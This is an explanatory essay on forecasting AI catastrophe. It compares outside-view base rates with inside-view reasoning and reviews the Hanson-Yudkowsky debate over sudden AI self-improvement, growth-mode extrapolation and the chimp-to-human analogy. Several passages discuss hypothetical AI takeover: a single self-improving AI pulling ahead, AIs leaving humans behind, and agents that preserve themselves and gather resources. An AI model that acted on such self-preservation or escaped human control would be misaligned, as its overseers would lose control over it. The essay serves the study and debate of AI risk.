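# AI doomers, the outside view, and the weight of species-level history in forecasting AI

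## What do the two sides mean by evidence from the history of species?

People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to end in catastrophe and people who think that fear is misplaced both often draw on what happened to other animals when humans reached their territory, how long species tend to survive, how brains evolved, and how fast human population and wealth have grown. Their conclusions differ widely. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, brought together forecasters from both sides. A concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 (roughly, human extinction or the collapse of civilization) at 20%, and a skeptical group put it at 0.12%.

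The two groups disagree partly because they started from different assumptions. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often ended less intelligent ones, as when large mammals vanished from most continents after humans arrived. Both groups are generalizing from the past, but they disagree about which part of it to generalize from.

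### The outside view and the inside view

The terms "inside view" and "outside view" come from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and the idea grew out of a bad forecast by Kahneman's own team. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes assembling a team in the 1970s to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, each member privately wrote down how long a finished draft would still take, and the guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, about other teams that had reached the same stage. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished, that the rest had taken seven to ten years, and that the present team was slightly below average. He had known all this when he made his own guess of about two years, but had not connected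 it to the guess. The team carried on and finished after eight years, by which time the education ministry had lost interest, and the book was never used.

The written guesses took the inside view, which means forecasting a case from a causal account of its own details, in this instance the chapters already written and the time they had taken. Fox's answer took the outside view: forecasting a case from how often similar past cases turned out a given way. The other curriculum teams were the reference class, the set of past cases with which a forecaster compares the new one. The 40% was a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurred within a reference class. A base rate commonly serves as a prior, the probability a forecaster holds before taking case-specific evidence into account. (Both "views" have since picked up looser meanings, and EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* records proposals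 to drop the terms.)

Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's range and the eventual eight years a fluke, and says it should not count as evidence for the outside view. He says the argument for the outside view is general and holds only if the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly.

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) made that general argument in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*. Decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique, neglect the statistics of the past, and anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios. Kahneman and Lovallo wrote that when people apply both methods with equal intelligence and skill, "the outside view is much more likely to yield ...". The textbook project shows why. Nobody on the team could have foreseen the particular divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic tangles that delayed it, and each was improbable on its own. But similar troubles had delayed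 earlier teams, so those teams' finishing times already reflected them.

Building projects provide the clearest numbers. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reports that cost forecasts missed by an average of 20.4% for roads, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels and 44.7% for rail, with no improvement over seventy years of records. Suppose engineers add up the labour, land and materials for a new road and arrive at £100 million. This is an inside-view estimate. Britain's Department for Transport corrects such estimates by adding a percentage based on the overruns of comparable finished projects, without needing to know what will go wrong with this particular road. According to the figures in Flyvbjerg (2013), *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, a funder who accepts a 50% risk of overrun would add 15% and budget £115 million, while one who accepts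 only a 20% risk would add 32% and budget £132 million. For a £100 million railway, the addition at the 50% level would be 40%, so even here the budget depends a good deal on the class in which the forecaster puts the project.

Philip Tetlock, a political scientist, ran forecasting tournaments that identified superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. In their book *Superforecasting*, he and Dan Gardner advise starting with the base rate and then adjusting. In an example quoted in Econlib's *Outside First* (2015), a superforecaster estimating whether a certain family owns a pet starts with the share of American households that own one, about 62%, and only then adjusts it using what is known about the family. The same approach applies to events that look unprecedented. According to *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*, a summary from Good Judgment,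 the forecasting company Tetlock co-founded, uniqueness is a matter of degree, and good forecasters look for comparison classes even when the event is the hunt for a single wanted terrorist.

Adjustment is as much a part of the method as the base rate. Tetlock and Gardner (2015), in *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters*, write that the economist Larry Summers corrected his staff's time estimates by doubling the number and moving to the next larger unit, so that an hour became two days. He would shrink the correction for an employee who astonished him by delivering on time. They also advise forecasters to leave some questions alone, such as who will win a presidential election twelve years away. Forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100 cover a much longer period, so people should be cautious about citing the tournaments as authority for a very low probability, or a high one.

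How far should a forecaster adjust? Lovallo and Kahneman gave a rule in 2003, which Collins, in *The outside view*, reproduces. Let *m* be the average outcome in the reference class, *x* the forecaster's own estimate for the case, and *r* the correlation, between 0 and 1, of such estimates with what actually happens. The adjusted forecast is then

*m* + *r* (*x* − *m*).

If a studio executive expects a film to earn $95 million, similar films average $40 million, and *r* is 0.6, the forecast should be $73 million. (The original worked example gets $62 million because it applies the 0.6 the wrong way round; by that method, a worthless hunch, with *r* at zero, would need no correction.) The rule applies to quantities like earnings, not one-off probabilities, but it helps distinguish two disagreements that people arguing about AI tend to confuse. One is about *m*, or which past cases AI resembles,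 and the other is about *r*, or how far to trust a chain of reasoning about machines nobody has built yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's two groups differed on the second. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments help much in predicting the future.

### Doomers and their critics

"Doomer" is an informal and often disparaging name for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People called doomers include some of the most prominent scientists in the field. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the journalist Garrison Lovely's introduction to a set of interviews on the subject, lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the interviewees. The word is also used in politics. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead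 official on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Many of the people called doomers reject the label. One objection, in *Some reasons to not say Doomer*, is that it turns a belief, which someone bases on evidence and could revise, into an identity.

The word "doomer" also covers people with very different estimates. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), an essay critical of such forecasts, reports that Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote a widely read scenario of AI takeover, has put the chance that AI extinguishes humanity at between one in five and one in three, without a date. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, says more than 10% within the next decade. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes that figure, along with Hinton's remark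 that 10% is "not unreasonable" but that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, quoted in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026), sees perhaps a 20% chance within a single year that AI stops people living normally because they are dead, enslaved or caught up in the resulting wars, which is a broader outcome than extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the earliest and best known of the group, considers extinction highly probable. These people are answering different questions with different deadlines, so their numbers can't be compared directly. "Doomer" is also an odd word for someone who says 10%, since that person expects humanity to survive.

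The critics also differ among themselves. The economist Bryan Caplan, who wrote the Econlib piece, holds about the strongest version of the outside view. He scoffs at any forecast of a specific major disaster because almost none come true, and he offers to bet against them. He thinks most people would forecast better from base rates alone, which is a stronger position than Tetlock's. Robin Hanson, also an economist, put a milder version to a mailing list of technology enthusiasts in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005). He asked whether people overestimate technical change because they picture the particular process that will produce an innovation and never look at how long similar innovations have taken.

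### Four kinds of species-level data

Species-level data are evidence about whole species over thousands to millions of years. Four kinds turn up in arguments about AI.

- Extinctions after a more capable species arrived, above all the loss of large animals after humans spread, support the more-capable-species argument: that AI endangers humans because the arrival of a more intelligent species has often ended less intelligent ones.
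- Survival times of species, our own included, help to show how often natural causes wipe a species out.
- The evolution of brains and of humans offers hints about how long it takes to produce intelligence, and about how suddenly abilities can grow once it appears.
- Long-run human growth, in population and in economic output, shows how rarely the pace of change has shifted in the past, and how large the shifts were.

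The four kinds of evidence bear on different questions. Extinctions and survival times bear on whether humans would survive the arrival of advanced AI, while brain evolution and economic growth bear on when it might arrive and how quickly things would then move. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a rough attempt to collect reference classes for AI risk, cites earlier research on both questions. On survival, it cites Toby Ord's estimates of natural extinction risk. On timing and speed, it cites Ajeya Cotra's use of biology to estimate when advanced AI will arrive and David Roodman's projection of economic growth from past growth. Getting from a forecast of timing or speed to a forecast of danger takes a further argument, for instance that people could not correct a fast-moving mistake in time, and that argument is inside-view reasoning whichever side makes it.

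### Why the labels mislead

Doomers use statistics as well as theory, since the more-capable-species argument is a base-rate argument. Freitas-Groff treats it as one, asking what share of species die out because a newly capable species or genus arises. The estimates for a fifty-year period range from zero to 67%, with a weighted average of 6.69%. For another reference class, threats to human existence such as asteroids, supernovae and bioterrorism, the weighted average over fifty years is 0.00539%. Both figures come from the outside view, yet the first is more than a thousand times the second. The choice of reference class alone can therefore produce a wider gap than the one between the Forecasting Research Institute's two groups, even without any disagreement about how AI works. The averages are rough, because Freitas-Groff had to make judgment calls about which cases to include and how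 to weight them.

Outside-view forecasters also need theory. Lovallo and Kahneman's example, again in Collins, is a chemical company planning a plant that will make olefins, a basic industrial chemical, by a new process. The obvious reference class is existing olefin plants. A better one may be chemical plants of any kind that opened with a new process, because the novelty of the technology may affect the outcome more than the product does. Past results alone don't settle which class is right, so the manager needs a theory of what causes plants to go over budget.

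With AI the same choice is much harder. If AI counts as a new species, the relevant record is what humans did to other animals. If it counts as an invention, the record is a long line of technologies that people survived, and if it counts as one more alleged threat to humanity, the record is mostly of threats that came to nothing. Each classification reflects a belief about what matters, whether that is AI's intelligence, its human manufacture, or the alarm it causes. *Model Combination and Adjustment* quotes Hanson, who prefers categories and judgments of similarity that a substantial community of researchers has already found useful on related problems, without claiming that one analogy is true and the rest false. This is a sensible check on private theorizing, but it favours the categories of existing disciplines, none of which developed to study machines more capable than people.

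Many doomers hold that almost any intelligent agent will try to preserve itself and gather resources. Freitas-Groff observes that this claim also has implications for the intelligent beings we already know, so we can test it against the record of animals and humans.

Flyvbjerg's work on construction supports both sides. He finds that the outside view helps most with projects an organization has never attempted before, which are the ones planners most want to treat as special cases. This strongly supports the doomers' critics. But he is describing projects that are new to their planners and use familiar technology. For unfamiliar technology, he says, the right reference class is harder to find, and a forecast based on historical precedent may miss extreme outcomes that have no precedent. Doomers can use this argument because human extinction would be such an outcome, but so could everyone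 who has wrongly predicted the end of the world.

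## How did the argument begin between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky?

In June and November 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared, about how suddenly AI would change the world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, later collected the posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

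In a post on their common ground, Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. They differed most over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this chance below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. Hanson thought machine minds would probably begin as emulations, computer copies of particular human brains, which competing firms would build and sell.

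Hanson was arguing from the outside view, and the long-run history of growth led him to think the world economy might soon double every few weeks.

### Hanson's growth modes

The method comes from Hanson's paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he first wrote in 1998 and revised in 2000. It starts from estimates of total world output over two million years. For most of that time people lived close to subsistence, so output was roughly population multiplied by a subsistence income. Hanson looks for a simple curve that passes near all 54 data points. A single exponential doesn't fit, because its doubling time is fixed and growth has sped up far too much, so he uses several in sequence. Each is a growth mode, a long period in which the doubling time stays roughly constant until a much faster mode overtakes it.

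To join two modes he borrows a formula from economics. If *x* is what the old mode produces and *y* is what the new one produces, total output is

(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*).

When *a* is 1, the two simply add up. A larger *a* makes the switch sharper, and an *a* near zero makes it very gradual. The best fit for the arrival of farming is an *a* of 2.4, a sharp switch, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. For industry it is 0.094, a gradual switch in which the old and new parts of the economy helped each other.

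| Growth mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 550 million BCE | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | about 152 times |
| Farming | about 4900 BCE | 909 years | about 246 times |
| Industry | 2020 CE | 6.3 years | about 144 times |

The last row looks odd because industry began well before 2020 and the world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. That doubling time is the rate the fitted curve is approaching. Output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and in the model this gap exists because the world was in the middle of a long transition.

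Suppose the next mode speeds up growth by as much as one of the earlier modes did. Dividing 6.3 years by 246 gives 0.026 years, or 1.3 weeks, and dividing by either of the other two ratios gives a little over two weeks. Hanson calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The date of the next transition is much less precise. Hanson first assumes that each mode lasts a similar number of doublings of output. Hunting lasted 8.9 and farming 7.6, but industry had already passed 9.2 when he wrote, so on that assumption the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. He gets a future date, 2072, only by using the 16 doublings of the brain-size era. A different way of counting gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. From these dates he concludes that the transition will probably come within a century.

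### How much rests on so few transitions?

There are only three speed-ups in the table, and one of them compares unlike things. The brain-size figure combines two trends in the fossil record. The largest animals doubled in mass about every 70 million years, while brain volume relative to body size (strictly, to body volume raised to the power 2/3) doubled about every 50 million. Adding the rates gives 1/50 + (2/3 × 1/70), or one doubling about every 34 million years. This is the growth rate of the biggest brain on Earth, while the next row gives the growth rate of human output, and Hanson says the two are not directly comparable. Without brains, he has two speed-ups from which to predict a third, which is too few to show how much such speed-ups normally vary.

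The choice of curve matters even more. Hanson also tried a sum of four exponentials, which fitted the past almost as well as his preferred curve, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. In that version industry arrives in two steps, with doubling times of 58 and then 15 years, so two of the past speed-ups are fairly small. The next doubling time could then be anywhere from under three weeks (0.05 years) to four years. When he tested both curves on data up to 1900, the sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, closer to the actual 37-fold than the 22-fold his preferred curve predicted.

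Hanson's published estimates changed accordingly. In June 1998 he announced the work to a mailing list in *Long-Run Growth Trends* and gave a range of one month to four years. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

The forecast's weakness is its sensitivity to the current doubling time. If the next speed-up equals the last one, the next doubling time is the square of the current one divided by the one before, or 6.3² / 909 = 0.044 years. Because the current doubling time is squared, any error in it counts twice. Replacing the fitted 6.3 years with the 15 years that Hanson could observe changes the answer from about two weeks to three months. Either would transform the world, but a forecast that changes this much with one input should not be stated to a decimal place.

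### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought Hanson was wrong to measure population and output. He cared more about what he called optimization, the power to hit a very small target in a very large space of possibilities. A working car is such a target, because almost every way of arranging its atoms produces something that can't be driven. Natural selection and human thought can both hit such targets.

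In his June post, "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", Yudkowsky argued that throughout Earth's history the optimizing process had stayed almost fixed while its products improved. Evolution produced cats that did not improve evolution, and people produced science that has not yet redesigned the human brain. There were a few exceptions, such as sex, which changed how natural selection worked, and optimization sped up after each one. An AI that could rewrite its own code would remove the separation between the optimizer and its product, because each improved version would carry out the next round of improvement.

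Hanson tried to summarize this argument in "AI Go Foom", and Yudkowsky replied with an analogy to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At constant speed, a graph of the distance covered over time is a straight line, but if the speed were proportional to the distance already covered, the graph would be an exponential curve. Yudkowsky expected something similar when an AI's output feeds back into its own ability. The AI's curve would stay flat while it was too weak to improve itself, then rise steeply once it passed some threshold.

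"The Weak Inside View" turns this into an objection to Hanson's forecast. Yudkowsky's example is Moore's law, the steady doubling in the power of computer chips. In 2008 he had no objection to extending the trend to 2015. But the trend depends on engineers, and all the data come from engineers whose neurons run at the same speed. If machines that think a million times faster took over the engineering, the cause of the trend would change, and he saw no reason for the old rate to continue. He thought a forecaster could still say that progress should speed up, but not by how much.

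Yudkowsky also thought Hanson's one-month doubling time could be too short or too long, depending on the next big invention. If it were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe in an economy that doubled about every seven years. If it were a self-improving AI, he thought a month would be far too long. Hanson answered that his estimate was unconditional, averaged over the possible inventions, and that he did not claim they would all produce the same growth rate.

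### The first replicator and the first brains

For examples of trends breaking, Yudkowsky went back further than Hanson had. "The First World Takeover" begins with the Big Bang and the nine billion years after it, in which, as he tells it, nothing much happened. Stars formed and burned out, but a long-lived star did not pass on its qualities to other stars. Then a molecule appeared that copied itself. Some of its faulty copies were better at copying, and for the first time improvements could build on earlier ones. An observer who knew only the history of stars could not have predicted a squirrel by extrapolating from it. Yudkowsky argued that only someone who understood the mechanism would have had a chance of seeing it coming, and he doubted that he would have managed it himself.

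"Surprised by Brains" makes the same point about intelligence through a dialogue between two observers who have watched evolution for billions of years and have never seen a mind. The Believer thinks that hominids, new creatures with language, might design complex machines in centuries. The Skeptic replies that brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing so, that evolution shows how slow design is, and that nothing the hominids have made compares with a dividing cell. These are all sensible outside-view objections, but the Skeptic is wrong. Even the Believer is too cautious. When pushed to make a wild prediction, the Believer suggests that a billion years from now, brains might take as little as a decade to design a machine with a thousand parts.

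The dialogue shows that a careful extrapolator can miss something enormous. It doesn't help estimate how often that happens, because Yudkowsky chose a case in which he knew the Skeptic would lose. Equally careful skeptics have been right about many predicted revolutions that never came. Yudkowsky wrote in "The Weak Inside View" that it would be interesting to know which method had done better when the two gave conflicting answers, and that he had trouble thinking of a historical case.

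### The same history as data and as warning

Hanson told Yudkowsky that he disagreed with nothing important in the story of the first replicator, but they drew different conclusions from the same events. Hanson's table lists the arrival of humans as one of several speed-ups of about the same size. Yudkowsky saw it as a change in how optimization worked, and thought it showed why tables like Hanson's stop being reliable.

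Hanson extrapolated from the size and frequency of past breaks, not from a smooth trend. But he had to assume that the next break would resemble the earlier ones. Yudkowsky attacked that assumption, complaining that using a single word, "singularity", for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", Hanson replied that any comparison leaves out some details. A hammer's weight and volume matter when you decide whether to carry it in a tool kit, while its length and whether it conducts electricity matter when you decide whether to hold it up in a lightning storm. Each description suits its purpose, and neither is deeper. Hanson preferred established categories, so he relied on economists' ways of describing growth, which he said thousands of researchers had tested over decades. Yudkowsky had worked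 out his own, which few others had adopted.

Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's theory in "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism". He reasoned that if changes to the optimizing process matter most, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. The record didn't fit this well. Of five main events in the fossil record, perhaps two matched the second group and none matched the first. Growth seemed to speed up about equally with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, although the theory seemed to imply that the first speed-up should be much the largest. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve farming.

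Yudkowsky said that Hanson was reading too much into the theory. Farming had not even occurred to Yudkowsky as a major innovation, although he granted that it had led to cities, specialists and writing. He also questioned whether population measures optimization at all. A new kind of wolf might burn 10% more energy and hunt 20% better. Once it had replaced the old kind, the same territory would support fewer wolves, even though evolution had produced a better hunter.

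Yudkowsky's point about biology is fair, but it weakens his own case. If we can't tell from the historical record how fast optimization was going, we can't use that record to confirm his account of optimization either. Hanson made much the same point, saying that if Yudkowsky could not connect his ideas to the historical record, he had better have other data to connect them to. Yudkowsky answered that he needed much less precision than someone predicting a doubling time, and he had already called such analogies "at best good for qualitative predictions".

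Hanson also conceded that his forecast might fail. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the sequence of growth modes did not continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half. That is a lot of doubt about his own forecast, and people who quote the two-week figure should be just as doubtful.

### Would one AI pull ahead of everyone else?

Rapid economic growth is not dangerous in itself, so the dispute over growth rates leaves open who would be in control. Hanson made a separate historical argument about control. He observed that the first form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of its rivals and that humans gained a vast lead over other animals, but that farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads over their neighbours. He attributed the difference to how easily knowledge leaks. A useful gene can't cross between species, while people can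 copy a better plough or a steam engine. He expected knowledge about AI to leak too, and he doubted that the first successful emulation project would be much more than a year ahead of its rivals.

Hanson had opened the November exchange with the example of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team showed the public the mouse for the first time, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Although this seemed a perfect case of self-improvement, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that these usually come from a wide community of users and builders. Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting". He said that if Hanson could compare a mouse to a bigger prefrontal cortex, the two of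 them did not seem to be thinking in the same terms at all.

Their most direct exchange was under "Surprised by Brains". Hanson asked what barrier would stop future innovations from spreading as they now spread between people. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that AIs would gain their advantage by rewriting their own minds, whereas a person can't install an improved piece of brain. Hanson then asked why the improvements would not spread to other AIs, and why an unfriendly AI would use them for war when it could trade. Yudkowsky also compared humans with chimpanzees there, a comparison that has since become an argument of its own.

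Hanson's question is a good one for anyone who expects a single machine to dominate all the others, but it is less reassuring about people. Several AIs could share every discovery among themselves while humans fell behind all of them. The boundary between people and machines would then be more like the one between species than the one between companies. Hanson relied on trade and self-interest to keep the peace, but the table of growth modes contains no evidence about whether they would.

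### How good are the old numbers?

In 2008, neither man said much about the quality of the ancient data. Hanson based his hunting mode on only two population estimates from before 10,000 BCE, about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million people 750,000 years ago. Growth from the first estimate to the common figure of four million people in 10,000 BCE requires between eight and nine doublings in two million years, or one every 230,000 years, which is almost exactly the doubling time in Hanson's table. That doubling time depends mostly on these two uncertain figures, which don't show whether growth between them was smooth.

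The figures for farming societies are more plentiful but may not be much better. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined the evidence on growth before modern times and judged it "mostly extremely unreliable". As far as Garfinkel could tell, one widely used set of population figures, for 10,000 to 400 BCE, goes back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The economist Michael Kremer used these figures in a well-known 1993 paper, and Hanson's output series takes its numbers for the same period from Kremer's source.

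Garfinkel was mainly criticizing Kremer's theory, not Hanson's. Kremer held that the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, so growth accelerates continuously. Garfinkel found very little evidence of this pattern in the period before the Industrial Revolution, and thought that a single transition around that time fitted at least as well. In the discussion below the post, he called Hanson's three exponentials the "neatest alternative" to Kremer, but thought it more likely that growth within each era was irregular, with a rough upper limit. If so, the hunting and farming modes have no true doubling times, and the ratios between them mean little.

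Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, adopted the continuous view and tested it more rigorously than anyone had before. The model covers world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Roodman did not go back further because earlier figures are especially conjectural, and because human society may have taken on its modern character only with language, some 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. Starting in 10,000 BCE excludes the brain-size mode and nearly all of the hunting mode.

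Without the random shocks that Roodman added, the growth rate in the model equals *s* × *y*^*B*, where *y* is world output and *s* is a constant. Growth is exponential if *B* is zero, but if *B* is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman gives an estimate of about 0.55 for *B*, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings that shorten at this rate fit into a finite time, so output reaches infinity on a definite date. With the shocks included, the median date is 2047, give or take 16 years.

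Roodman did not believe that output would become infinite, and he found it paradoxical that a very good description of the past predicted something impossible. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had already fitted a similar curve to world population and, apparently as a joke, forecast an infinite number of people on Friday, 13 November 2026. But the population growth rate peaked in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

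The model also fits two periods poorly. When Roodman fitted it only to earlier data, it gave low odds to output as high as that of 1820, 1870 or 1913, so the nineteenth century looks like a real break with the past. This favours Hanson's idea of separate modes. But growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts, and also slower than Hanson's formula implies. Under that formula, the growth rate when two modes are equal is the average of their separate rates, so by about 2020 the economy should have been doubling every twelve or thirteen years. By Roodman's figures, the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

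Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with Garfinkel about which theory should get the benefit of the doubt. Christiano argued that three exponentials should fit better than one accelerating curve even if they are wrong, because they have more adjustable numbers, yet they fit the data since 1500 terribly. Garfinkel replied that foraging, farming and industrial societies seem to work in fundamentally different ways, and that this counts for as much as simplicity. *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, by the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, notes that the period since the Industrial Revolution is far shorter than the earlier ones and has seen far faster growth, which nobody disputes.

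That much is enough to undermine a forecast that the future must resemble the last fifty years. It can't support a forecast of two weeks, or of 2047. Christiano's own reading of the growth record was "maybe, maybe not", which he considered an important change from assuming that things will carry on as they are. Roodman added that Hanson's separate modes do not avoid the paradox of infinity. If the next mode doubled output in days or weeks, the one after it could arrive within days and double output in seconds. (By Hanson's ratios, a mode that doubled in two weeks would give way to one that doubled in an hour or two, which hardly changes the point.)

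### What Hanson has said since

Hanson still makes the argument, but with rounder numbers. *The Great Cycle Rule* gives doubling times of roughly 35 million years for animal brains, a quarter of a million for foragers, a thousand for farmers and fifteen for industry. Hanson admits that nobody can be very sure of patterns on this scale, but says "we'd be crazy not to notice" them. The industrial doubling time is now fifteen years instead of the fitted 6.3, which makes the forecast growth slower. Repeating the earlier calculation with the new figures gives a next doubling time of between three and twelve weeks.

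In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson predicts that within a century or so the economy will start doubling every month or faster, and that the transition will take less than five years. He also proposes testing his model against the past. If he is right, foragers' capacity to support themselves grew at a fairly smooth rate throughout their era, even if disasters sometimes cut their numbers. Garfinkel instead expects that human evolution and changes in climate made growth especially irregular over those hundreds of thousands of years. Hanson calls the data for the period "pretty poor".

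## Does the step from apes to humans show that AI could improve suddenly?

Yudkowsky and many people since have argued from the arrival of humans alone, without Hanson's other speed-ups, by comparing humans with chimpanzees.

1. Human and chimpanzee brains differ only modestly in size and design.
2. Humans have enormously more power over the world than chimpanzees do.
3. So a modest change to a mind can have an enormous effect on what it can do.
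4. AI may work the same way, so a modest change to an AI could make it vastly more powerful, with little warning.

The first premise is about right. The human brain has the same main parts as a chimpanzee's and is three to four times as large, at roughly 1,350 cubic centimetres compared with a little under 400. The two lineages separated perhaps six to eight million years ago, which is recent by the standards of animal evolution. Scott Alexander's essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have about four times as many as chimpanzees. The second increase led to guns and spaceships, although the first had changed little.

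Nobody disputes the second premise. The first problem is with the fourth, because several million years is not sudden on a human timescale, so the argument needs some way to convert evolutionary time into engineering time. Alexander tries matching 500 million years of evolution to the history of AI since the mid-1950s, which makes the seven million years between the common ancestor and modern humans correspond to about one year. He calls the comparison forced, and it is, because there is no reason for AI development to keep pace with evolution in a fixed ratio.

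### What Yudkowsky infers from the fossil record

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to draw more exact conclusions from human evolution. The paper is about returns on cognitive investment, meaning how much extra intelligence you get from a given amount of extra brain, computing power or design work. If an AI can use its gains to improve itself further, how quickly it improves depends on whether those returns hold up or diminish.

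He explains why with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A nuclear reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If *k* had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. A very small difference in the materials would have turned a safe experiment into a disaster, and Fermi could predict which would happen because he understood the physics.

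Yudkowsky applies the same idea to machines that improve machines. With *k* below 1, each round of improvement makes the next one smaller, and progress fizzles out. If *k* is slightly above 1, growth speeds up across the whole economy at a pace people can follow, which he takes to be roughly Hanson's view. He expects *k* to be far above 1, with each round taking little time. (He says the reactor is only an illustration and proves nothing about AI.)

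Human evolution is Yudkowsky's main evidence against the fizzle. If intelligence became much harder to improve as it rose, each new step should have taken far longer than the one before. His rough dates give 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus*, an early upright relative of ours, to *Homo erectus*, but only 1.8 million from there to *Homo sapiens*. A critic could say that these are just three named fossils, and that the second step may have been a much smaller improvement. Yudkowsky answers that brain size, tools, campfires and signs of speech all seem to have advanced at a steady or slightly rising rate, though he admits that this is hard to quantify.

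His argument from energy is more careful. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allowed it to do the same thinking on 19%. If more thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favour saving the energy, and brains would shrink. Instead, they grew to several times their earlier size. Better designs must therefore have made additional brain tissue more worth having, just as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting. He concludes that larger brains and better thinking brought real gains throughout the period, and that these gains did not require exponentially more hardware, since a fourfold increase was enough.

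Much stronger selection on brains in the later stages could have hidden a growing difficulty in improving them. Yudkowsky thinks selection probably did get stronger, but he uses standard results from genetics to limit how much difficulty this could have hidden. A new mutation that raises its carrier's reproductive success by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population. If it spreads, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to nearly 9,000 generations. So if each improvement to the brain had raised reproductive success by far less than the last, evolution would have slowed almost to a halt.

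This rules out a sharp fall in how much each improvement helped its carrier reproduce, but that benefit doesn't show how much cleverer the improvement made the carrier. If people chose the cleverest available mates, someone only slightly cleverer than the rest could have had many more children. Yudkowsky raises this possibility himself and accepts that it would weaken the inference to machines, since an AI working on a scientific problem gets no disproportionate reward for being slightly better than its neighbours.

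He then compares engineers, who can imagine a whole design and adjust it, with natural selection, which has to proceed through small changes that each bring an immediate benefit. This is why wheels that turn freely are so rare in living things. He expects whatever was easy for evolution to be even easier for engineers. If it took eighty years to build an AI as capable as *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if it took another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. He regards human intelligence as a small addition to what chimpanzees already have.

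The argument so far is that intelligence does not get steeply harder to improve at around the human level. I think this is well supported, and it counts against anyone who is sure that progress must stall there. But evolution improved hominids from outside, at a pace they did not control. To get from steady returns under evolution to an intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky has to add that an AI would improve itself, and the fossil record contains no example of that.

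### Christiano's reply

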